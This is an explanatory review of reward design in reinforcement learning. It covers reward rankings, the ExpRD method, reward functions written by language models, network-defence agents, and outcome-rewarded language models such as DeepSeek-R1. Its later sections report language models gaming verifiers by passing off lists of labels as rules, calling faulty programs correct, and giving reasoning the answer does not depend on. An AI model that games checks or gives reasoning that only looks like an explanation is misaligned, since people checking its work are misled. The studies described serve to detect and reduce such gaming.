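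Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if every pair of rewards keeps its order, −1 if every pair swaps, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Leaving ties aside, a reward that beat another in the first ranking had only about a 53% chance of beating it in the second. The other comparisons, between further discount factors and between two learning rates, gave values from 0.04 to 0.12.

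Some individual differences were very large. In 1,000 further runs with the reward [−1.0, −1.0, −1.0, 0.1], agents were fed for about 94,000 steps during training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99.

These correlations probably overstate how poorly a good reward transfers to other settings. Many of the 5,196 rewards did poorly in every setting, and the order of rewards that do about equally badly is random. Changing the discount factor also changes which policy is best under a given reward, so part of the effect is unrelated to learning.

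A second experiment partly avoids both objections. It tested four algorithms with 107 rewards that the participants had tried, all valid in the easier placements. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], looked excellent with DDQN and useless with A2C, and 30 more runs still averaged about 139,000 fed steps with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. For both A2C and PPO, the best of all 107 rewards was the plain [0, 0, 1, 1].

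Booth and colleagues then looked for overfitting among the participants. Twenty-two had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easier placements. The team retrained agents on all the rewards these participants had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms.

"Clearly" means a margin of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. The test did not account for the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen. It therefore shows that people often discarded a reward that would have worked better with a different algorithm or settings. It does not show that the reward they kept was better for their own set-up, so some of the 15 may have chosen badly.

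In an extreme case, P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 138,092 fed steps with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 1,031. The second reward is roughly the first multiplied by a hundred. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can disrupt an algorithm tuned for small numbers, which may have happened here.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to state the task and judge the agent, and another to use as a training setting that is retuned whenever the algorithm changes. If researchers use one reward for both purposes, a comparison of two algorithms may only show which one the reward was tuned for.

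### Scoring a reward before training

Retraining an agent after every change to the reward function is slow, and the result depends on the learning algorithm. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, score a reward function without training an agent. A person who knows the task ranks some recorded episodes from best to worst. A program then ranks the same episodes by their total reward under the proposed function and compares the two rankings with Kendall's tau.

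Their example is a car that can drive safely, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. A driver who is safe nine times in ten and crashes once in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, though most people would prefer the car to stay parked. With this driver included, there are four options and six pairs. The reward agrees with the human ranking on five pairs and disagrees on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Each of the three returns looks reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when the options' average returns are compared.

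The researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, taken mostly from Booth and colleagues' data. Without help, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time with the score, and 95% with both the score and a chart of the two rankings. The test favoured the score, because the "expert" ranking came from the true task measure and the test ignored the time needed to produce that ranking.

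All of this evidence comes from one small grid. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a simulated craft must land between two flags. Its reward has eight weighted terms, and 11 practitioners, all with at least a master's degree, had to set the weights to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Everyone could see the return their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the overall score.

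Agents trained on the rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the other five. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, about the largest possible with that average, which implies that one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four almost never did. With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but four near-total failures out of five suggest that the difficulty is not limited to Hungry Thirsty. The work was also slow, with participants adjusting their weights about 50 times without the score and 44 times with it.

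### Computing a reward with only a few entries

If people are bad at choosing the numbers, a program could choose them. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a method called ExpRD for tasks that originally give a reward only at the goal. ExpRD searches for a new reward function that is easy to learn from but non-zero in only a few states, so that a person can still read it.

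They call such a reward sparse, but the limit is on how many states have a non-zero reward, not on how often the agent visits those states. This is closer to a limit on the length of the reward function.

The method requires the new reward to preserve the right behaviour. It first computes the best policy under the original reward and, for each state, how much better the best action is than the next best. Under the new reward, that policy's action must be better than any other by at least the same margin in every state. Any policy that is best under the new reward is then also best under the original one, so a loop like the bicycle's cannot become the best policy.

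The program picks the most informative reward that meets the constraint, meaning the one that best separates right actions from wrong ones over several time horizons. For a horizon of h steps, it compares the target action with another action by counting only the rewards in those steps.

Suppose an agent in a corridor needs ten moves to earn 10 at the goal, with a discount factor of 0.95. Going forward is worth 10 × 0.95⁹ = 6.30. Going back one step first wastes two moves and is worth 10 × 0.95¹¹ = 5.69, so the true gap is 0.61. An agent that looks only four steps ahead sees no reward either way and a gap of zero. ExpRD counts such shortfalls and adds them up over all states, wrong actions and horizons:

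informativeness = −Σ max(0, true gap − gap within h steps).

The highest possible informativeness is 0. Potential-based shaping reaches it if each state's potential is its exact value, but this gives nearly every state a nonzero reward. ExpRD instead limits how many states can have rewards, for example to five besides the goal. It starts with none of these and, at each step, adds the state that raises informativeness most and recalculates the best rewards.

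Devidze and colleagues tried it on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms. They also built a reward by hand that gave +1 for the right action and −1 for any other in five important cells, mostly room entrances. The agent trained on this reward settled on poor behaviour.

They attribute this to the well-known flaws of handmade subgoals. For example, an agent could step through a doorway for +1, step back from an unmarked cell for 0 and repeat this forever. It would collect 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, which is more than the goal's maximum value of 10. The agent learned the task when ExpRD chose the rewards for the same five cells. It also learned well when ExpRD picked the cells itself, even with a budget of three.

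In the second task, the agent moved along a line and had to pick up a key near one end, then reach the goal at the other. It learned nothing with the original reward. Positions on the line are continuous, so the researchers divided it into 20 segments, which made 40 simplified states because the agent could be in each segment with or without the key. The agent was able to learn from a reward confined to five of these states. One of the largest values in this reward was for picking up the key, which nobody had specified as a subgoal.

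The method's main limit is that it needs to know the rules of the environment and the best policy with its values, so somebody must already have solved the task, at least in simplified form. It suits a teacher training a new learner, including a person in an educational game or a training simulator, but not a designer facing an unsolved problem. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), adds a version that adjusts the reward to the learner's current policy. Another version drops the expert and has the agent design its own rewards with the help of exploration bonuses. The experiments in the thesis still use small tasks such as the rooms and the line with the key.

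### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have also automated the trial and error of reward design by having language models write rewards as program code. According to *RDA* (2026), Eureka started this approach. In Eureka, a language model proposes several reward functions, the system trains agents on each, and the model revises the best one using statistics on its separate terms. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the related systems L2R, which fills in a template, and Text2Reward, which writes dense rewards from a description of the task.

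Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied why such rewards go wrong. They had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write shaping rewards from descriptions of grid tasks. In some cases the model could then revise its reward up to three times, after short training runs and automatic warnings about likely faults. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded in five of the tasks.

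| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After revision | Handmade reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a key, open a door, reach the goal (8×8 grid) | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Find a key along a corridor of rooms | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Cross a gap in a strip of lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Find the goal in four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

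Shaping helped most where the agent had to do several things in order. In the last two tasks, which are mostly navigation, agents did best with the original sparse reward, and even the human designers' hints lowered the average.

One of the most damaging faults would be familiar to Booth and colleagues' participants. In the first task, one of the model's reward functions gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, an endless run of such steps is worth 2, while reaching the goal in these grids gives a reward of at most 1. Other reward functions failed because the model misread the interface, for instance by mixing up the codes for actions.

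In the first task, success depended far more on the choice of reward than on chance in training. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five of the model's rewards, using five random seeds for each. Differences between the rewards accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success.

The revisions worked largely because the model was given advice about typical mistakes. When it was given only the success rate and average reward of its last attempt, success was 69% in the first task and 12% in the corridor. With a general list of common faults, but no diagnosis of its own reward, it reached 88% and 71%. When Wang and colleagues put this list and a full description of the interface into the first request, the first attempts improved too. The larger Claude Opus 5 then averaged 91% and 84% at the first attempt and 99.9% in both tasks after revision. Across three models and two tasks, revision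 raised the average in five cases and lowered it in one, but none of the six differences was statistically reliable, so the benefit of revising was now uncertain.

Automatic warnings can also do harm. One warning, which exposed the walking in circles, fires when the reward is high and the success rate is low. Two simulated running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero. The program therefore reported reward hacking after every round, and the model responded by removing terms that had been helping. Replacing this warning with one based on the trend in returns stopped the false alarms, but the resulting agents were not reliably better than those trained on the model's first attempt. For the hopping robot, training longer on the standard reward helped more than any of the rewritten rewards.

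## Network defence agents trained with five different rewards

Most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study shaped a reward that would have worked without shaping. Researchers who train agents to defend computer networks usually do the same. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical reward, which subtracts 2 when an attacker takes over a machine, subtracts 1 when the defender repairs one and adds 0.1 when the defender leaves the network alone.

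*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared rewards of this kind with much shorter ones. Agents that received +1 whenever the attacker controlled no machines usually protected the network better. The paper presents this as a success for sparse rewards, but in many of the tests a good defender received the +1 at almost every step, so its reward was not sparse.

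### Two simulated networks

In the first simulator, Yawning Titan, Bates and colleagues linked 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines in a chain. The attacker always enters at the same machine and can spread only from machines it already controls. It attacks in 90% of steps and otherwise does nothing, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network or repair a machine. In one version of the task, it can also place a decoy to stop an attack. Each episode lasts 100 steps.

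The order in which the attacker and defender move matters a great deal. If the attacker moves first, the defender can repair the damage before the step ends, but if the defender moves first, a successful attack stays in place until the next step. In a third arrangement the order alternates, so the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row.

The second simulator, MiniCAGE, is a faster version of the one built for CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) checked in *CybORG++* that the two versions give matching scores. MiniCAGE models a factory network of 13 machines in three zones, for users, enterprise servers and operations. The attacker starts on a user machine and tries to reach the operational server that keeps the factory running. The defender can never remove the attacker from that first machine, but has 145 actions, including analysing a machine, removing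 malware, placing decoys and completely restoring a machine. A complete restoration counts as a repair.

### Five rewards and a separate score

| Reward | In the chain | In the factory network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user zone |
| Defeat | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
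| Clean and defeat | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Count | −1 per compromised machine | Not tested |
| Penalties | −1 per compromised machine, −0.5 per repair, −0.25 per decoy | The competition's own penalties |

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) gives the competition's reward formula. At each step the defender loses 0.1 for each ordinary machine the attacker fully controls (except the one the attacker started on), 1 for each server the attacker fully controls, 1 for making a repair, and 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The best possible total is 0, which the defender can't achieve if it makes even one repair.

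Returns under different rewards are not comparable, so Bates and colleagues scored every agent by the largest number of machines compromised at any moment during a step. Suppose the attacker holds two machines and takes a third, and the defender then repairs one. A reward computed at the end of the step would be based on two compromised machines, but the score is three. When the attacker moves first, no defender in the chain can average below 0.9, because nine in ten attacks succeed before it can respond. When the defender moves first and has decoys, the best possible score is 0.

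Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network and turn order, and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. They mainly used PPO with a software library's default settings and repeated the experiments with DQN. The table shows the PPO agents' average scores when decoys were available.

| Reward | Chain, all sizes and turn orders | Factory network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.69 | 1.29 |
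| Defeat | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Clean and defeat | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Count | 6.29 | Not tested |
| Penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 |

The averages for the chain mostly reflect the 50-machine version, where the most machines can be compromised. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on the clean reward reached the best possible score, as did all 25 trained on "clean and defeat". None of the agents trained on the count or the penalties did, and they averaged 12.5 and 10.1 compromised machines respectively.

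In the factory network, the clean reward beat the competition's penalties by only 0.12 of a machine, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

### Why counting the losses worked badly

The count is as short as the clean reward and almost identical to the score, so its poor result is surprising. When the attacker moves first, a defender that repairs the newly compromised machine at every step gets the highest possible return under either reward. That return is 0 under the count, but agents trained on the count averaged about −490, so training had failed to find this policy.

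Bates and colleagues ruled out negative rewards as the cause. In a chain of ten machines, a reward of 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise worked about as well as the clean reward, while +1 per uncompromised machine worked about as badly as the count.

The size of the rewards may matter more. PPO trains a policy together with an estimate of future returns, and the standard version puts one shared limit on the size of both updates. Bates and colleagues also shifted the clean reward by various constants and found that large errors in the estimates could use up this limit, leaving little room for the policy to improve. The count can reach −50 per step in the longest chain, so training with it may have had the same problem. None of their tests checked this by dividing the count by the number of machines.

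Penalising repairs and decoys made almost no difference to the average in the chain (6.21 against 6.29). The difference between rewarding a clean network and penalising losses was larger, and both of those rewards are short. These results are therefore weak evidence against elaborate rewards as such.

The ranking also depended on the algorithm, as it did in Booth and colleagues' tests. DQN agents trained on the clean reward did better overall than those trained on the count, averaging 1.48 compromised machines against 3.80. But when the defender moved first, the DQN agents trained on the count did best, averaging 0.77 against 2.12 for those trained on the clean reward.

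### A penalty that disappears

Agents trained only to avoid total defeat did worst. In the chain with the attacker moving first, their average return was 0.0, the best possible, while the attacker held about nine machines. In the 50-machine version, the attacker held 23. This reward gives no penalty for losing 49 of 50 machines, so the agents had no incentive to lose fewer.

Bates and colleagues also point out that the defender receives the penalty less often as it improves, so it has less to learn from. This would be a problem even if total defeat were the only thing that mattered. A defender that loses the whole network in half its episodes can compare many defeats with many escapes, but one that loses it once in a thousand episodes has almost nothing to compare, although that one defeat may be serious. The defender earns the clean reward, by contrast, more often as it improves.

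In a long chain, the penalty may be rare from the beginning, because an unopposed attacker needs about 56 steps to take 50 machines and even badly chosen repairs slow it down.

An agent can also forget a danger it has learned to avoid. DQN learns from a limited store of recent experience. According to *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), once the last catastrophe drops out of that store, the agent's estimates no longer steer it away from the states that led there, so it returns to them. A larger penalty does not help, because the store no longer holds any examples of it. To prevent this, the paper proposes a second network that learns to recognise dangerous states and lowers the agent's estimates when the agent approaches one.

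Another remedy is to make failures more common during training. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. The researchers saved the starting points of episodes that had ended badly and began some later episodes from them. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not rise.

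Adding the defeat penalty to the clean reward did help in the hardest setting, a 50-machine chain with alternating turns, where the average number of compromised machines fell from 27 to 18. The penalty may give a weak defender something to learn from before it can keep the network clean, and it matters less as the defender earns the +1 more often. An average of 18 is still poor, since the best agents trained on either reward averaged 0.94.

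### Repairs that cost nothing

A repair takes a machine out of service, so the competition's reward deducts 1 point for each one. The clean reward has no such penalty, yet agents trained on it made fewer repairs in the factory network, 66 per 100 steps compared with 86 for agents trained on the competition's reward.

The difference comes from where the agents made their repairs. Agents trained on the clean reward made 63 of their 66 repairs in the user zone, while agents trained on the competition's penalties made only 16 of their 86 there and 57 on enterprise machines. The clean reward's +1 stops once the attacker leaves the user zone, so agents trained on it learned to keep the attacker there. They also removed malware about five times as often, which is a lighter action than a repair but works only before the attacker has full control of a machine.

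Bates and colleagues attribute this to the relative size of the penalties. Repairing a user machine or an enterprise server incurs a penalty of 1 point. Repairing a user machine avoids a penalty of only 0.1 per step, so it takes ten steps to make up for the repair penalty, and the attacker may return before then. Repairing a server avoids a penalty of 1 per step, so the immediate rewards favour waiting until the attacker reaches the servers. By then the attacker still holds user machines from which it can attack again, so the defender has to keep repairing. Repairing a user machine is worth more than 0.1 per step because it blocks the route to the servers, but an agent has to learn this from penalties that arrive much later.

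Other penalties are equally hard to justify. Losing an ordinary machine in the operational zone carries a penalty of 0.1, the same as losing a user machine, although the operational-zone machine is much closer to the operational server. The penalty for losing the operational server is 1, the same as for any other server, although the attacker is then one action away from the disruption that carries a 10-point penalty.

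The penalty for repairs still matters in the competition's successor, CAGE Challenge 4. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that it made up 41.4% of the points lost by one of the two defenders that researchers use for comparison, and 40.3 of the 50.9 points between the two. The defenders' scores would have been much closer if the penalty had been half a point.

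However, agents trained on the clean reward do not always make few repairs. In the chain with the attacker moving first, they made a repair at all 100 steps, while agents whose reward penalised repairs made 81. When the defender moved first and had decoys, the clean-reward agents made 0.6 repairs and the penalised agents made 41. The clean-reward agents made few repairs where another action protected the network better. The clean reward would not discourage repairs even if they interrupted people's work.

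The agents trained on the competition's penalties also performed well below what is possible with those penalties. They lost about 99 points per 100 steps, while an agent in Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, lost only 16 against the same attacker. That agent was based on the competition's winning entry, trained for three times as many episodes and chose its decoys by a fixed rule. It made at most 16 repairs, since each repair loses a point. The penalties can therefore produce an effective defender that makes few repairs, but training with PPO's default settings did not produce one here.

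### The server that runs the factory

Agents trained on the clean reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, about nine times as often as agents trained on the competition's penalties (0.03). Those trained on "clean and defeat" allowed 2.56 disruptions per episode, even though their reward included a penalty for them. In the worst 5% of results, the attacker held an average of 3.11 machines with the clean reward and 2.02 with the competition's penalties.

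Agents trained on the clean reward lost an average of 1.37 points per step under the competition's scoring, compared with 0.99 for agents trained on the penalties. The clean-reward agents had a lower median loss, at 0.97 compared with 1.09, so a minority of very bad results probably raised their average.

Bates and colleagues suggest that better tuning might remove the extra disruptions. Alternatively, the best way to protect the operational server may be to give up the enterprise machines and keep the attacker busy there, a strategy they consider untenable in a real network. A factory owner might disagree if a stopped production line cost far more than a few compromised servers.

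The score cannot settle this because, although it is independent of the training rewards, it gives the same weight to a receptionist's computer as to the operational server and leaves out repairs. Someone whose real goal was uninterrupted production would have preferred the agents trained on the competition's penalties.

### Short, but seldom rare

The clean reward is easy to earn because every episode starts with a clean network. In the chain, even a defender that does nothing earns the first +1 whenever the attacker is idle in the first step, which happens in one episode in ten. Over a million training steps, that adds up to more than a thousand rewards, compared with about two for random play in Montezuma's Revenge.

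A good defender receives far more reward. In the chain with the attacker moving first, agents trained on the clean reward collected the +1 in all 100 steps. Once an agent is competent, it misses a point almost immediately after any mistake, so the reward is then dense as well as succinct.

In 2023, Bates and colleagues called the competition's penalties "sparsely distributed", because a good defender seldom incurs one, but in 2026 they called the same penalties dense. Their 2023 experiments tested whether adding a positive reward for uneventful steps would help an agent that already learned from the penalties. The added reward did not significantly improve the agent's performance, and the larger version made it worse against one of the two attackers.

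An earlier experiment came closer to separating the effect of a simple reward from that of a rarely earned one. In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) kept the +1 reward for a clean network the same and changed how often a defender could earn it. When the defender moves first and has no decoys, a step can end with a clean network only if the attacker is idle, so the defender can earn the +1 on only about 10% of steps. With decoys, the defender can block the attack and earn the +1 every time. The table gives the average number of compromised machines.

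| Machines in the chain | Clean, no decoys | Count, no decoys | Clean, with decoys | Count, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 | 1.36 | 8.42 |

Without decoys, agents trained on the count did better than those trained on the clean reward in every chain of ten or more machines, but with decoys the clean reward produced better agents at every size. The clean reward's wording and length were the same in both cases, so its success depended on how often the agents could earn it. Decoys also make the network easier to defend, but that helps agents trained on either reward, and those trained on the count improved little.

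Whether a reward is too rare to learn from depends on the algorithm. In 2026, Bates and colleagues returned to the ten-machine chain without decoys, where only 10 of 25 agents trained on the clean reward had found the best policy. After they separated PPO's two updates and tuned its settings, all 25 found it.

### The two conditions

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards provided that the reward is aligned with the goal and the agent can encounter it often enough during training. They say sparse rewards work well in network defence partly because episodes begin in or near the desired state, and they do not claim that such rewards are better everywhere.

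In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) removed three important servers from the competition's reward, and the trained agents left those servers undefended. Adding a bonus for protecting them worked in a network of 16 machines, where agents chose a protective action about 91% of the time. The bonus largely stopped working in the largest networks, which had up to 61 machines. The researchers suspect that it had become too rare or too small a part of the total reward.

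*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern outside network defence, with a simulated two-jointed arm. One group of arms lost a point at every step until they reached a target and stopped there, while another group had a guiding reward based on distance. The first group learned more slowly but eventually reached the target two to three times as fast. On the harder version of the task, they also scored higher on the guiding reward than the arms trained on it.

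The evidence from network defence is mixed. Dasgupta (2026), in *Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a shaped reward made defenders learn faster and perform better. The reward included information on which machines are important and which are compromised.

All of these defenders worked in simulators. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers do not take turns and can change their methods, and that the score they used relies on information a real defender would not have. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

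A designer can at least check the second condition before training. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained agent reached the goal by chance, and judged ten times in 20,000 steps to be enough. They used this rule to set the time limit for each attempt on four real robots, which then learned their tasks from camera images within two to three hours.

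## Language models rewarded only for the final result

A language model learning mathematics by reinforcement learning usually gets its first reward quickly, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the model that became DeepSeek-R1-Zero could solve 15.6% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek could therefore reward correct final answers without rewarding the steps, and the model's score rose to 77.9%.

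The reward depended only on the final answer, not on how the model reached it. Models trained the same way have switched between languages in their reasoning, listed examples when asked for a rule, and called faulty programs correct.

### Sixteen answers to one question

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang and colleagues describe this in the same terms as a robot's task. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward is typically zero until the answer is finished, when a verifier gives it a single score. In mathematics, the verifier can be a program that compares the final answer with the known one. In programming, it can run the model's code on a set of tests.

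DeepSeek used a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

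Every token in a response gets the same advantage, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. If the model makes a mistake and corrects it before reaching the right answer, training reinforces the mistake too. This partly averages out over many responses, because useful steps appear more often in responses that reach the right answer than in those that don't. But training doesn't consistently reinforce or discourage a habit that has no effect on the final answer.

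### Groups with nothing to compare

If all 16 answers are wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all 16 are right. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of such a group. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p and writes G answers, it is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Chance that an answer is right | Groups of 16 with identical rewards |
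|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 85% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no right answer, so the model learns nothing from the reward for those groups. It still has to write all 16 answers, and DeepSeek allowed each one to run to 32,768 tokens, a limit it later doubled.

Smaller groups make the problem worse. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a model trained on open-ended questions in groups of four, with a reward for matching the reference answer exactly. Over several hundred training steps, the model earned nothing for its answers and at most 0.2 for using the right format. When the researchers instead gave partial credit for overlapping words, the average task reward was 0.23 by the fifth step. As with the robot learning ball-in-a-cup, the new reward distinguished a near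 miss from a complete failure, though it was given no more often than the old one.

A group of attempts that all receive the same reward can still change the model a little. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model, and the penalty applies even when every advantage is zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. On these problems, the penalty dominated the updates, so training mostly kept the model close to the earlier copy.

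*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that a model tended to perform worse at points in training when more of its problems had only wrong answers (a correlation of −0.86). This is partly expected, because a weaker model fails more problems. One remedy, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) attributes to a method called DAPO, is to discard groups of answers with identical rewards and sample again. Each update then has right and wrong answers to compare, but generating the discarded answers still takes time.

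### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted terms, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in a later version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that they left the reasoning itself unconstrained because human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. The same argument supports rewarding AlphaGo only for winning.

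During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work, often after writing "wait". But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its original training text. Because the reward depended only on the final result, a correct solution that switched languages received the same reward as one written entirely in English, just as a Go program receives the same reward for winning by half a point as by ten.

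For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers collected thousands of readable examples for the model to imitate. They then added a third term to the reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this term slightly reduced performance, but the developers kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

The new language term competes with correctness. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the format is always right, so the format term can be set aside. A correct answer reasoned entirely in the wrong language then earns 1, the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the right language. Under the old reward, only the correct answer would have earned anything. The language term made the reward function longer but didn't make rewards more frequent, since the language score arrives together with the score for the answer.

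The table shows how the model's scores changed along the way.

| Stage | American competition (AIME 2024) | Chinese competition (CNMO 2024) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| After imitating readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language term | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

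Guo and colleagues attribute the drop at the second stage to the small number of examples. The final model recovered on the American competition but not on the Chinese one. Its training differed from R1-Zero's in several ways, including the use of much material unrelated to reasoning, so the language term may account for little of the gap between the two models on the Chinese competition.

### Reasoning the answer does not depend on

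Even readable reasoning may have little to do with the answer that follows it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026).

The first is causal importance. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. They then compared the probability the model assigned to its final answer at each point with the probability it assigned after the full reasoning. If the model assigns its answer a probability of 90% before it writes any reasoning, and this never changes, the score is zero.

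The second measure, sufficiency, concerns what a reader can learn from the reasoning. The researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks, rewarding only its final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before it started reasoning. In one task, it had to mirror, crop and otherwise rearrange a grid of numbers. It got better at producing the right grid, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan that left out the intermediate grids.

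The model probably didn't need the reasoning on tasks where both measures ended low. On those tasks, models trained to answer immediately were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than models trained to reason first. On the other tasks, reasoning first raised accuracy by about 18 points. So the reward had not damaged reasoning that the model relied on to find the answer. But the reasoning may still mislead people who read it to check the answer, because it may look like an explanation without being one.

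Outcome rewards did not always have this effect. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, and reasoning that was clear before training tended to stay clear. Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to have the model imitate 64 explanations written by a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. On eight of the worst tasks, this step led to a final causal importance of about 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency of about 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and higher accuracy.

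The other remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward. This generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could exploit the sufficiency term by copying the question into its reasoning. The researchers therefore also scored the reasoning with any restatement of the question removed, and still found an improvement. They tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

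### Lists that passed as rules

The models in those experiments gave correct answers, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, April 2026) describes models that earn the full reward without doing the task.

The model reads descriptions of several trains, some travelling east and some west, and has to find a general rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the proposed rule to the trains in the question and checks that each gets the right label. It cannot just compare the answer with a stored one, because many rules can be correct and each can be written in many ways.

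Some models listed the labels. An answer stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound and so on passes because it gets every label right, but it would be useless for any other train. Other models disguised the list as a rule by stating that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, each identified by name.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked each answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones. The table shows results for some of the models. Each model attempted 1,000 problems, 250 of them in the hardest group.

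| Model | Hardest problems solved with a real rule | Shortcuts on the hardest problems | Shortcuts on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
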